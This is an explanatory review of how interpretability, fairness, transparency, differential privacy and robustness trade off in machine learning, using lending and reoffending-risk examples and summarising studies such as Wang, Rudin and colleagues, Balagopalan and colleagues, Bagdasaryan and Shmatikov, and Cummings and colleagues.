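The measure is crude. On two of the three datasets, it ranks an ordinary decision tree as harder to understand than a neural network, even though a person can trace a case through the tree by answering one question at a time. Jo and colleagues therefore also used their own judgement to rate how easily a person could work through each model.

At the same level of disparity, the best complex model was on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate than the small trees, which is the accuracy lost to interpretability. A random forest beat the two-level trees by 6 points on the credit data, and a neural network beat them by 3 points on the reoffending data. The true loss may be somewhat smaller, because the program often ran out of time before finding the best three-level tree and could learn from only 2,700 of the income records, while most of the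 other methods had no such limit.

How much accuracy was lost for fairness depended on the data. On the reoffending records, the small trees' accuracy ranged from 55% to 68%, with disparities between zero and 25 points. On the income data, their accuracy varied by no more than 5 points.

The small trees regularly came close to full parity, but the other methods rarely did. Jo and colleagues attribute this to the strict limit on disparity, whereas the other methods only adjusted how strongly they discouraged it, so the result is not evidence that simplicity itself makes models fairer. A model can also reach near-perfect parity and be of little use. About 45% of the defendants reoffended, so a model predicting that nobody would reoffend would treat every group alike and be right about 55% of the time.

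### A scorecard for predicting reoffending

*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020), by Wang, Han, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, found a smaller loss of accuracy. The team used 1,954 records from Broward County and about 250,000 from Kentucky to predict six categories of crime within six months and within two years. They measured accuracy by AUC, the share of pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender in which the model gives the reoffender the higher risk score.

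For two-year predictions, the best interpretable and best black-box models differed in accuracy by 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points in Broward County and by 0.7 to 0.9 points in Kentucky. Using a model outside the place where it was trained made a larger difference. When Wang and colleagues trained interpretable models in Broward County and tested them in Kentucky, accuracy at predicting any new crime within two years was 4.6 to 12 points lower than for models trained in Kentucky.

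The interpretable models varied greatly in simplicity. An EBM, the additive model with a curve for each input, was among the most accurate in Kentucky. The simplest models came from RiskSLIM, a method that finds short scorecards with whole-number points. Its Kentucky scorecard for any new crime within two years gives one point for at least two previous arrests, another for at least three and another for at least five. Totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3 correspond to risks of about 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%. A judge could work this out without a calculator, but the scorecard gives everyone with the same number of arrests the same risk, whatever else is in their record.

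Wang and colleagues published the AUC for each racial group, which makes it possible to see who lost accuracy when the model became simpler.

| Group in Kentucky | EBM | RiskSLIM scorecard | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 75.1% | 70.8% | 4.3 points |
| Black | 74.2% | 70.5% | 3.7 points |
| Other | 69.6% | 62.0% | 7.6 points |

The gap between Black and white defendants narrowed from 0.9 to 0.3 points, but only because the scorecard was less accurate for both, which is a form of levelling down. Accuracy fell most for people in the "Other" category, who made up 2.5% of the data. They also reoffended less often than other people with the same score, so the scores overstated their risk by comparison. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had too few examples of this group to learn from. The researchers left the group out when they concluded that both models were approximately fair.

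That conclusion also depends on their choice of fairness measures. They tested whether a score meant the same risk for each group and whether the AUC was similar across groups. They did not test whether people who never reoffended got equally low scores in each group, which is closer to the issue in the COMPAS dispute. They argued that requiring equally low scores would involve a subjective judgement about whether inputs such as previous arrests are racially biased.

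Wang and colleagues did not try to make their models fairer, because many of the available methods would have made the models harder to understand. Some methods transform the inputs, so that "number of previous arrests" becomes a mixture of variables with no everyday meaning. Others alter the scores afterwards, so the published scorecard no longer determines the result. They thought it more promising to build fairness into the training of an interpretable model, which would need new algorithms. Jo and colleagues later built decision trees this way.

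### Who gets the understandable decision?

Langlade and Laberge (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, used optimisation to find how much fairness towards a particular group can vary among models within a chosen margin of the best accuracy and below a chosen size. They tested scoring systems and decision diagrams, which are similar to decision trees. Limiting model size left less room to trade accuracy against fairness and sometimes harmed particular subgroups disproportionately. A lender that insists on a very short scorecard may therefore have fewer fair alternatives.

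Some developers combine a simple model with a complex one. In these hybrid models, a short list of rules handles the cases it covers and a black box handles the rest. One such model predicts that defendants aged 30 or over with no previous crimes will not reoffend, applies two more rules of this kind, and uses a random forest for everyone else. The design can improve average accuracy, but only the people covered by the rules get a decision they can follow.

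In *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) measured this inequality by comparing the share of each group's cases that the rules decide and taking the difference between the highest and lowest shares. If the rules decide 70% of men's cases and 40% of women's, the disparity is 30 percentage points. They trained about 10,000 models with each of four methods on reoffending, income and employment data. Some models had a disparity close to 100 points, meaning the rules decided nearly every case in one group and almost none in another. With one of the methods, Black defendants in the Broward County data were generally less likely than others to have their cases decided by the rules. The disparities were usually largest when the rules decided between a quarter and three quarters of all cases.

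They then restricted training to models whose disparity on the training data was at most 5 points. Disparities on new data fell substantially, accuracy hardly changed, and the rule lists grew only slightly, if at all. Differences in selection rates and true positive rates also often shrank, although the limit did not apply to them. In one set of models where the rules decided most cases, tightening the limit from 25 points to 5 reduced the average gap in true positive rates between men and women from about 25 points to 18.

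The limit did not make the treatment of individuals less arbitrary. Many people, about as many as before, would get a rule-based decision from one model and a black-box decision from another that was equally accurate.

### When fairness makes a model simpler

Fairness and simplicity can also support each other. Ferry and colleagues report an earlier finding that fairness constraints can reduce overfitting and lead to models with fewer parts. Suppose a lender's decision tree uses an applicant's postcode because of an accidental pattern among past borrowers. If using the postcode also widens the gap between groups, a fairness constraint may remove it, leaving a shorter tree that works as well or better on new applicants.

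Simplifying a model doesn't reliably harm disadvantaged groups. When Jabbar Zare and colleagues limited the disparity in who got a rule-based decision, accuracy rose slightly in some cases, which they think may reflect less overfitting. The strictest limits made the rule lists a little longer. Ferry and colleagues describe a study that varied the number of inputs available to a model and measured the effect on demographic parity and equal opportunity. The results depended mainly on how closely group membership was related to the other inputs and to the outcome. A lender therefore can't tell whether removing inputs will make its model more or less fair without testing the simplified model on its own applicants.

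## Does openness expose unfairness and put trust where it belongs?

A lender can check whether its model treats two groups unequally without knowing how the model works, because it needs only the decisions and the outcomes. Supporters of transparency expect openness to also show why any gap exists, and to help people judge when to rely on the model. Some regulation is based on the same expectation. Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022), in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*, point out that US rules justify the notices explaining credit refusals as a way to prevent discrimination.

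### Tracing a gap to its cause

With a points scorecard, finding the source of a gap takes only arithmetic. If *w*₁ is the number of points for the first input, and *a*₁ and *b*₁ are that input's average values in groups A and B, then

difference in average score = *w*₁(*a*₁ − *b*₁) + *w*₂(*a*₂ − *b*₂) + …

Take the scorecard that adds 20 points for five years in the same job and subtracts 15 for each missed payment. In group A, 60% of applicants have been in the same job that long, and applicants have missed 0.4 payments on average. In group B, the figures are 50% and 1.2. Job history adds 20 × 0.1, or 2 points, to the gap between the groups' average scores, while missed payments add 15 × 0.8, or 12 points. The lender should therefore check its payment records first. It may find label bias in them, or that B's members really do miss more payments, but it can't determine which from this calculation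 alone.

Openness about what a model is built to predict can also help. Knowing that the US health-care score predicted cost helped researchers trace its racial bias to lower spending on Black patients. A list of the most influential inputs would not have been enough, because the fault lay in the choice to predict cost.

### What explanations leave out

Many researchers hope that post-hoc explanations can also expose unfairness in black-box models. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, examined 175 articles and found seven kinds of claim about how explainability benefits fairness, each with serious problems.

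| What explanations are supposed to do | A main objection |
|---|---|
| Make a system fair, in some unspecified sense | Fairness has conflicting meanings, and a fully transparent model can be unfair |
| Show whether a model is fair | How much a model uses race or sex is a poor guide to its selection and error rates |
| Show where unfairness comes from | The answer depends on unstated assumptions about what counts as unfair |
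| Help developers reduce unfairness | Removing patterns specific to one group can make its predictions worse |
| Help people judge fairness | Explanations can mislead, and nobody has properly tested what affected people need |
| Make people see a system as fairer | They may be wrong to see it that way |
| Let people apply their own idea of fairness | Common methods don't show them which decisions to change |

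Researchers commonly use explanations to check whether a model relies on a sensitive input such as race or sex. Deck and colleagues object that a model can ignore race and still produce large racial gaps, because other inputs, such as a postcode, carry much of the same information. LIME and SHAP, two common explanation methods, do not account for these correlations. Conversely, when base rates differ between groups, a model may need to use group membership to equalise selection rates.

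Treating any use of group membership as unfair also makes the moral assumption that differences between groups come from personal choices and not from injustice. In Deck and colleagues' example of college admissions tests, some applicants can afford training and repeated attempts, so the same score may mean different things in different groups. A model that uses an applicant's group membership can adjust for this. A developer who sees that the model relies on group membership and removes that input could make the model less fair.

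Despite these objections, explanations can reveal an input that nobody had thought to question. But a regulator who cares only about outcomes may not need them.

### When explanations are worse for some groups

A post-hoc explanation is a small model that imitates the black box, and it may do so better for some people than for others. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how faithfully four explanation methods imitated two kinds of black box, using data on finance, health care, college admissions and US justice. The average difference in fidelity between groups reached 7%, and for some disadvantaged groups fidelity was as much as 21% below the overall average. People in these groups are more likely to receive reasons that do not describe what the model did.

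Unequal fidelity can also distort an audit. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the black box approves applicant *x* and 0 if it refuses, and let *e*(*x*) be the imitation's answer. The imitation's error is *e*(*x*) − *f*(*x*). Averaging these errors within each group and subtracting gives a theorem that Balagopalan and colleagues proved:

gap in *e*'s approval rates − gap in *f*'s approval rates = average error in A − average error in B

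Suppose the black box approves 70% of group A and 55% of group B, a gap of 15 points. The imitation approves 68% and 63%. Because it underestimates A's approval rate by 2 points and overestimates B's by 8, it shows a gap of only 5 points. An auditor who studied the imitation would miss two thirds of the disparity, even though nobody had tried to hide it.

The theorem concerns net errors. If the imitation wrongly approves ten people in a group and wrongly refuses ten others, the errors cancel and the group's approval rate is correct. An auditor would correctly measure the gap in approval rates between groups, but those 20 people would get explanations for decisions the black box never made.

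Balagopalan and colleagues reduced the differences in fidelity by balancing the groups, or giving some groups more weight, when they trained the imitation. Some differences remained, and the best method varied between datasets. In a simulation, larger differences in fidelity could lead to less accurate decisions for some groups.

Ferry and colleagues describe another large study that looked beyond fidelity to qualities such as stability, and often found worse explanations for minority groups. The size of the problem depended on both the black box and the explanation method. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) trace part of the problem to sparse data. A simple approximation tends to fit badly where a model has seen few similar people, which is more often the case for minorities. They also point out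 that no existing measure captures whether different groups are equally able to understand an explanation and act on it.

Explanations can also make an unfair model look fair. Ferry and colleagues cite research in which the reverse happened, and explanations of a fair model wrongly suggested that it relied on sensitive inputs.

### Can an explanation prove that a model reasons fairly?

Popoola and Sheppard argue that post-hoc methods can never prove this if they can only feed inputs to a model and observe its outputs. Their definition of fair reasoning compares people from different groups who are identical in every detail relevant to the task. The explanations for these people should follow the same distribution:

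P(*E* | relevant details, group *a*) = P(*E* | relevant details, group *b*)

Here *E* is the explanation. A lender could fail this test even if it approved both groups equally. Popoola and Sheppard imagine a woman and a man with the same finances who both get loans, but the model penalises her more for her debts and rewards him more for his income.

One of their two arguments concerns limited access. An explanation method tries only some inputs. Two models might agree on all of those inputs but treat actual applicants differently. The method would explain both models in the same way, even if only one was fair.

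This is a good reason not to accept a favourable explanation as proof, but it supports a weaker claim than Popoola and Sheppard's conclusion that post-hoc methods are "structurally incapable" of certifying fair reasoning. The argument depends on the auditor testing different inputs from the ones the lender receives. An auditor who reruns real applications through the system in use will at least know how it treats those people. The formal statement also has a gap, because the definition applies to explanations, so two models with identical explanations for everyone must both pass or both fail. For one to be fair and the other unfair, the definition would have to apply to the models' actual reasoning, which needs its own definition.

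The other argument, from Popoola and Sheppard, is that nobody can establish fair reasoning from the data without causal assumptions. To learn whether an applicant's group affected her explanation, an auditor would have to compare her with the same woman in the other group, but the data show each person in only one group.

An auditor needs no causal assumptions about society to test whether a model uses group membership directly. If the model takes sex as an input, the auditor can change "female" to "male", leave everything else alone and see whether the output changes. Indirect effects are harder to test. If a female applicant had been a man, she might have had a different job history or income, and the auditor has to decide which of those details to change as well. That decision requires causal assumptions, and choosing which details are relevant is partly a moral choice.

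Interpretable models have the same problem. Anyone can see that a scorecard deducts points for a certain postcode, but the scorecard does not show whether the postcode is standing in for race. Popoola and Sheppard therefore seem generous in rating interpretable models as able to meet four of their five requirements by design.

### Do explanations help people know when to rely on a model?

Many AI systems only advise a person, who makes the final decision. A loan officer should follow good recommendations and override bad ones. Four things can happen:

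| | The officer follows it | The officer overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Correct decision | New mistake |
| **Recommendation is wrong** | Mistake goes through | Mistake corrected |

An explanation can make people's decisions more accurate without making them better at spotting a model's mistakes. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time about whether applicants will repay, and an officer follows 70% of its recommendations, chosen at random. She is right 62% of the time (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20%). If an explanation persuades her to follow 90%, still chosen at random, her accuracy rises to 74%. With a model that was right only 40% of the time, the same change would lower her accuracy from 46% to 42%.

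*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review of such experiments, reports that people made better decisions with explanations in some studies, but it was unclear whether the explanations had helped them think or had only persuaded them to trust the model blindly. Explanations often failed to help people distinguish good advice from bad, and in many studies the explanations made matters worse.

The same can happen when people see the model itself. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some people saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight inputs, but every version gave the same predictions for ordinary apartments, so differences in behaviour came from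 how the researchers presented it.

In the first experiment, people who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-input black box. Everyone would have done better on ordinary apartments by accepting the model's predictions.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. They also made worse price estimates than people with a black-box model for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People with no model estimated that apartment's price better than either group.

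A second experiment with lower prices gave similar results. In the third, people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those with the formula became better at correcting the model's mistakes. In the fourth, some people saw a note saying that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula had overloaded people with information, as Bell and colleagues suspected in their smaller user study. A loan officer may therefore gain more from a warning that an applicant is unlike the people in the training data than from a full explanation of how the model works.

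### When reliance changes the fairness gap

A person who overrides a model can also change how its errors fall on different groups. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 600 people to decide whether each of 14 short biographies belonged to a professor or a teacher. The model gave everyone the same recommendations, eight right and six wrong. The wrong ones all followed gender stereotypes, labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

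One group of participants saw no explanation. A second group saw highlights on words related to the job, such as "research", and a third saw highlights on words associated with gender, such as "husband" or "dance". The highlights came from two real models that reached the same conclusions from different words. Both models were simple enough for the explanations to describe them faithfully, so inaccurate explanations cannot account for the results.

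Neither kind of explanation made people more accurate. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary, that people who saw gendered words were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation than those who saw job-related words, but their overrides were no more likely to be correct. They tended to reverse stereotyped recommendations whether these were right or wrong, which narrowed the gap in error rates between men and women. People who saw job-related words tended to accept the stereotyped recommendations, and the gap widened.

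In this study, the gap in error rates between women and men can narrow without participants judging more accurately. The model mislabels three of the four women professors and none of the three men professors, a gap of 75 points. Suppose a participant overrides four recommendations. Two were wrong, for a woman professor labelled a teacher and a man teacher labelled a professor. The other two were right, for a man professor and a woman teacher. The participant corrects two mistakes and makes two new ones, so she is still right about 8 of the 14 cases. But the error rates for professors become 50% for women and 33% for men, a gap of 17 points. The gap for teachers shrinks by the same amount.

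Whether that counts as an improvement depends on the aim. Female professors are less likely to miss out on suitable jobs, but some male professors and female teachers are now affected by errors that the model did not make. An employer that looked only at the smaller gap might wrongly conclude that explanations had helped its staff find the model's mistakes.

The study used lay people and a task in which 43% of the recommendations were wrong, so experienced recruiters with a better model might behave differently. It is still evidence that showing people which words a model used does not reliably lead them to fairer decisions.

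Participants also rated the model as less fair when they saw gendered words, although its recommendations were identical, so their ratings reflected how it appeared to reason rather than how it treated people. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) cites two conditions under which an explanation could support trust: the user must understand the model's true reasoning, and that reasoning must match what the user already finds acceptable. The experiment shows why meeting the second condition is not enough to justify trust. People found the job-related words acceptable, but the model that used them made just as many stereotyped mistakes.

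### Why a rise or fall in trust is not a measure of success

Explanations can increase trust without giving people any useful information. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who received empty explanations trusted the system about as much as people who received real ones. Deck and colleagues cite research in which people's views of fairness depended mainly on whether they liked the outcome. A lender could therefore score higher on trust in surveys by adding meaningless explanations, and higher on fairness by approving more loans.

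People may also say they are more confident in a model without relying on it more. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two-input formula rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than people with the eight-input black box, but they did not follow it more closely. When the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices, they detected no difference in confidence.

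Openness can lower trust as well. In 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that people who disclosed using AI in their work were consistently trusted less. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, a report on the study from the researchers' university, writes that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Milder wording, such as a statement that a person had reviewed the AI's work, did not prevent the drop. The drop was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

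These experiments measured trust in the person or firm using AI, not in the AI system. A follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann), found that disclosure made people see the work as less typical, the worker as less committed and the result as less authentic. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent studies in journalism also suggest that disclosing AI use can reduce readers' trust.

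The penalty gives people a reason to hide their use of AI, even when AI does not affect the quality of their work. Hiding it is risky, though, because Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use of AI than when people disclosed it themselves. They suggest that the penalty may fade as AI becomes more familiar.

None of this shows whether disclosure was good or bad for the people who received it. Students who trust a professor less for using AI to grade essays may be right if the AI grades badly, or wrong if it grades more consistently than a tired professor would. Meeting Onora O'Neill's aim of trusting the trustworthy but not the rest requires evidence about both trust and performance.

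Suppose 60% of customers trust each of ten lenders, five with reliable models and five with unreliable ones. All ten publish their test results, and average trust falls to 45%. Publication has worked well if trust in the unreliable lenders fell to 30% and trust in the reliable ones stayed at 60%, but it has done harm if the reverse happened. A survey that reports only the average can't distinguish the two cases. A useful test would compare how often people rely on a system when it is right with how often they rely on it when it is wrong.

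### When people adapt to a published rule

Besides the risk of leaking personal data, publishing a rule has a side effect that audits of past decisions do not reveal: applicants can change their behaviour to satisfy it. Economists and computer scientists model this as a game with two moves. The lender first publishes its rule *f*, which gives 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. An applicant with details *x* then chooses new details *x*′ to make the following as large as possible:

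*v* × *f*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *v* is what the loan is worth to the applicant, and *c* is the cost of changing from *x* to *x*′. The applicant makes the change if it secures a loan and costs no more than the loan is worth.

Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, one at each whole-number score from 0 to 99. Everyone whose original score is at least 60 would repay a loan, and nobody else would. A loan is worth £200 to each applicant. Raising a score by one point costs £10 in group A and £20 in group B, perhaps because A's members have savings they can move between accounts. Raising a score doesn't make anyone more likely to repay. It is therefore worth paying for up to 20 extra points in group A, but only 10 in group B.

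| Rule | Lowest original score approved in A | Lowest original score approved in B | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 60, secret | 60 | 60 | 100% |
| Cut-off of 60, published | 40 | 50 | 85% |
| Cut-off of 70, published | 50 | 60 | 95% |
| Cut-off of 80, published | 60 | 70 | 95% |

Publishing the original cut-off lets 20 poor prospects in group A and 10 in group B get loans. The lender can respond by raising the cut-off, but no single cut-off is right for both groups. A cut-off of 70 still gives loans to ten poor prospects in A, while a cut-off of 80 excludes ten people in B who would have repaid. Both cut-offs lead to the same number of mistakes, but a lender that loses more from a default than from a missed customer will choose 80, which harms group B.

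Applicants also pay for the adjustment. At a cut-off of 80, good prospects spend a total of £3,200 to get loans that they would have got without spending anything under the secret rule. Separate cut-offs of 80 for A and 70 for B would restore perfect accuracy, but they would not save applicants this money, and the law may forbid them.

Publishing a scoring rule has better results when applicants respond with genuine changes. An applicant who raises her score by paying off debts may become more likely to repay, so the published rule helps both her and the lender, but it may still favour people with money. Similarly, extra training may teach a college applicant something useful, but not everyone can afford it.

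Individual explanations create a smaller version of the same problem, because telling a refused applicant what would change the decision reveals part of the rule. Researchers call the effort of following such advice the cost of recourse. In the example, an applicant ten points short would have to spend £100 in group A and £200 in group B. Ferry and colleagues report that some explanation methods consistently give certain groups advice that is harder to follow, and that researchers have developed others to equalise the effort.

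Secrecy has drawbacks too. Applicants who don't know the rule cannot challenge a mistake in how the lender applied it, or learn which debts to pay off first. The rule may also leak to only some applicants. If only group A's members learn about the cut-off of 60, perhaps through brokers, the lender will approve those with original scores of 40 or more, while B's members still need 60. The difference between the groups is then 20 points, compared with 10 when everyone knows the rule. The lender makes 20 mistakes instead of the 30 it would make if it published the rule, but all 20 favour group A.

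A lender can limit the damage by scoring things that applicants cannot easily change without becoming better borrowers. Total debt is safer to score than the number of accounts it is spread across. The lender may have to give up some inputs that predict repayment well only while applicants don't know the lender uses them.

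## Do privacy and robustness safeguards conflict with equity and openness?

A lender can keep its customer records secret and still leak personal data through its model. Models tend to make more confident predictions about people whose records were in their training data. In a membership inference attack, an outsider enters a person's details, checks how confident the prediction is, and guesses whether that person was in the training data. If the lender trained the model on customers in a debt-relief scheme, a correct guess reveals that the person was in the scheme.

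Trustworthiness includes both privacy and robustness (stable performance when inputs or conditions change). The usual methods for achieving either can make a model less accurate for some groups or make its decisions harder to explain.

### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect the result of a calculation. Suppose *M* is a partly random method for training a model, and *D* and *D*′ are datasets that differ in only one person's record. The method is differentially private if, for every set *S* of models it might produce,

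P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ exp(ε) × P(*M*(*D*′) is in *S*) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. When ε is 1 and δ is 0, including someone's record can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. A δ above zero allows a small chance that this limit fails. Researchers typically choose an ε between 1 and 10. At 8 the factor is nearly 3,000, but this describes the worst case. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* that, at an ε of 8, an attacker choosing among 18 or more equally likely candidates has at most an even chance of picking the one who was in the training data.

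The usual way to train a neural network under this limit is called DP-SGD:

1. Take a random batch of records. For each one, calculate the gradient, which is the change to the model that would most quickly reduce its error on that record.
2. Shrink any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit. This step, called clipping, caps each person's influence.
3. Add the gradients together, then add random noise to blur what remains of each person's influence.
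4. Change the model slightly in the resulting direction, and repeat with a new batch.

Clipping and noise both affect small groups most. A model makes larger errors on people who differ from most of those in its training data. Their records therefore produce larger gradients, which normally help correct those errors, but clipping limits this effect. The noise is also larger relative to a small group's contribution. For example, suppose a batch has 240 borrowers from group A and 10 from group B, and each gradient is clipped to a maximum size of 1. In a direction its members share, group A can contribute up to 240 to the summed gradient, and group B up to 10. Noise with a typical size of 5 is about 2% of A's maximum contribution but half of B's.

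The same groups are also the most exposed without privacy protection. Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, showed that, under simplifying assumptions, the effect of one person's record on the model's output is inversely proportional to the size of that person's group. Removing one of a group's 10,000 records hardly changes what the model has learned about the group, but removing one of 50 may change it enough for an attacker to notice.

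### How much accuracy each group loses

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, measured how differentially private training affects the recognition of handwritten digits. Their training set had only 500 images of the digit 8, against about 6,000 of each other digit. An ordinary model recognised 97% of the eights and 99% of the twos. A model trained privately, by clipping gradients and adding noise, recognised 77% of the eights and 98% of the twos. Clipping alone or noise alone lowered accuracy on the eights only to 93%, so most of the loss came from combining them. The few clipped gradients from the eights were too small to overcome the noise. Training for longer did not close the gap.

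The same pattern appeared in data about people. When 500 of 30,000 training photographs showed darker-skinned faces, private training reduced accuracy at classifying gender more for those faces than for lighter-skinned ones. It also reduced accuracy more for tweets in African-American English, which made up 1,000 of 61,000 tweets, than for the rest. Group size was not the only factor, though. A privately trained model that classified plants and animals did well on reptiles despite having relatively few pictures of them.

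Weakening privacy doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Neither Private Nor Fair* (2020) reports that, in a smile-detection test, the accuracy gap between women and men grew during private training even when privacy was weak (ε = 16.2). The gap grew less under stricter privacy, but accuracy was lower for everyone, which is another form of levelling down.

Results from recent experiments are more mixed. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, trained networks on six datasets with an ε of 5. Private training lowered accuracy on all six and widened the accuracy gap between groups on four. The effect on fairness also depended on the measure used. On US income data, for example, private training widened the gap between men and women in accuracy but not in AUC, the share of positive–negative pairs that a model ranks correctly.

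An earlier study had attributed the extra unfairness to developers reusing settings that suit ordinary training. Demelius and colleagues tried up to 384 combinations of settings per dataset. Choosing the most accurate settings for private training narrowed the accuracy gap on three datasets, but brought it back to the ordinary model's level only on the reoffending records. Trying many settings also leaks a little information about the people in the data.

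Suleymanov and colleagues tested private training on six real datasets and one synthetic dataset. Accuracy stayed acceptable for some groups, but for others, often small ones, it fell to little better than chance.

Chest X-rays provide the best counterexample to a conflict between privacy and equity. Berrada and colleagues started with a network already trained on 14 million ordinary public photographs, and used private training only to adapt it to X-rays. On one dataset, AUC was 89.24% with an ε of 8 and 89.97% without privacy. On another, it was 79.53% with privacy and 81.14% without, and differences between groups defined by age, sex and race were no larger overall than in the model trained without privacy.

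Starting from a model trained on public photographs cannot fully explain the result, because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's face model did too. Berrada and colleagues also had hundreds of thousands of X-rays and used unusually large batches, which reduce the effect of the noise. They caution that the result may hold only for groups above a certain size. In *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, Xu and Chen (2026) proved that for a simple kind of network, public data may not help if it differs too much from the private data. In their analysis, the damage to a group depends on its share of the data and on how strong its distinguishing features are compared with the noise. A lender might be able to start from a tabular foundation model trained on computer-generated tables, but these experiments did not test one.

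Developers can also try to even out the privacy risk itself. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) describes a modified DP-SGD that did this with almost no loss of accuracy on two tabular datasets and a loss of about 2% on two image datasets.

Making a model fairer can in turn affect privacy. To measure fairness, the lender usually has to collect sensitive details such as race. Ferry and colleagues describe a study in which fairness constraints raised the risk of membership attacks most for disadvantaged groups, because the model had to fit their few records more closely. Suleymanov and colleagues tested five fairness methods and did not find this pattern in general. Some methods lowered the risk for particular groups and others raised it, depending on the type of model and the size of the group.

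### Why a guarantee of both leaves only a constant rule

In 2019, Cummings and colleagues proved that no training method can satisfy strict differential privacy, where δ is 0, and also guarantee equal true positive rates, unless it gives up any useful accuracy. Ferry and colleagues outline the proof, which combines two facts:

1. **Privacy keeps every rule possible.** Suppose the method sometimes produces a certain rule from the lender's data. Changing one record at a time can turn that dataset into any other. Each change can divide the rule's probability by at most exp(ε), so the probability may become tiny but never reaches zero. The method could therefore produce the same rule from any dataset.
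2. **A fairness guarantee forbids some rules.** The method must never produce a rule from data on which that rule is unfair.

Together, these mean that the method can only produce rules that are fair on every possible dataset. The only such rules are to approve everyone or refuse everyone, because any rule that approves some applicants and refuses others is unfair on some dataset. In one such dataset, the rule approves everyone in one group who would repay and refuses everyone in the other group who would repay, so the true positive rates are 100% and 0%.

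Exact equality is hard to reconcile with differential privacy even when a small δ is allowed. Adding one borrower to the data will often make a fair rule unfair. If changing one record would make a rule unfair, a method that guarantees exact equality can never choose that rule on the changed data. By the definition of differential privacy, its chance of choosing the rule on the original data is then at most δ, perhaps one in 100,000.

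Accepting a small gap between the groups, and a small chance of exceeding it, avoids the conflict. Cummings and colleagues gave a method that scores every candidate rule by its error plus its unfairness, then picks one at random, strongly favoring low totals. Privacy requires that even very unfair rules keep a tiny chance of selection. Because this method takes too long when there are many candidates, they also devised a faster version. The theorem is therefore a weak reason to expect conflict in practice. A lender needs a rule that is fair to its own applicants, and the datasets for which no useful rule works may look nothing like its applicants' data.

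### What explanations give away

Openness can weaken privacy too. Some explanations work by example, so a refused applicant might see the record of a similar borrower who defaulted. Others leak information less directly. Cresswell points out that the weights LIME gives a person's features can depend on whether that person was in the training data, and cites attacks that exploit this.

Ferry and colleagues report that explanations are more likely to expose unusual people and hard-to-predict members of minority groups, partly because their records are more likely to appear in the explanations. Attackers have also used information about a model's fairness to help reconstruct sensitive details, such as sex, about people in the training data.

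A lender can prevent much of this leakage by training the model privately. Any calculation that uses only the finished model has the same privacy guarantee, so the lender can publish the scorecard, or explain its decisions as often as it likes, without further risk to the people in the training data. The guarantee doesn't cover explanation methods that go back to the original records.

However, private training may make the explanations worse. Cresswell cites a 2024 study in which it severely reduced the fidelity of post-hoc explanations for many types of model and data. Private training also does not protect the applicant who asks for the explanation. Adding noise to the explanation would protect her, but she might then get different reasons each time she asked. Ferry and colleagues add that for minority groups, the noise can make it hard to discover which inputs act as proxies for group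 membership, which an auditor looking for discrimination needs to know.

### Robust models and unequal errors

Researchers often test robustness with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the model fail. The main defence is adversarial training, which finds the small change to each training record that most increases the model's error, then trains the model on the altered record.

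Cresswell cites several 2021 studies in which adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered inputs and widened accuracy gaps between classes. Classes are the categories a model sorts inputs into, which may be types of object rather than groups of people, so these studies are only indirect evidence about equity.

The same thing could happen to people applying for loans. Suppose a lender raises its cut-off score from 60 to 65 to guard against applicants who game their scores. Among applicants who would repay and don't manipulate their scores, 5% of group A and 20% of group B score between 60 and 65. The higher cut-off lowers the true positive rate for these applicants by 5 percentage points in group A and 20 in group B. A safety margin excludes a larger share of a group's qualified applicants when more of them score just above the old cut-off.

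Fairness methods can also make a model less robust. Cresswell cites research showing that these methods can move people's records closer to the boundary between approval and refusal, where a small change is enough to reverse a decision. But fairness and robustness can also improve together, as they did in a 2022 study he cites. This is plausible when one input harms both. For example, a model that relies on postcodes may fail when a neighbourhood changes, and may also disadvantage its residents.

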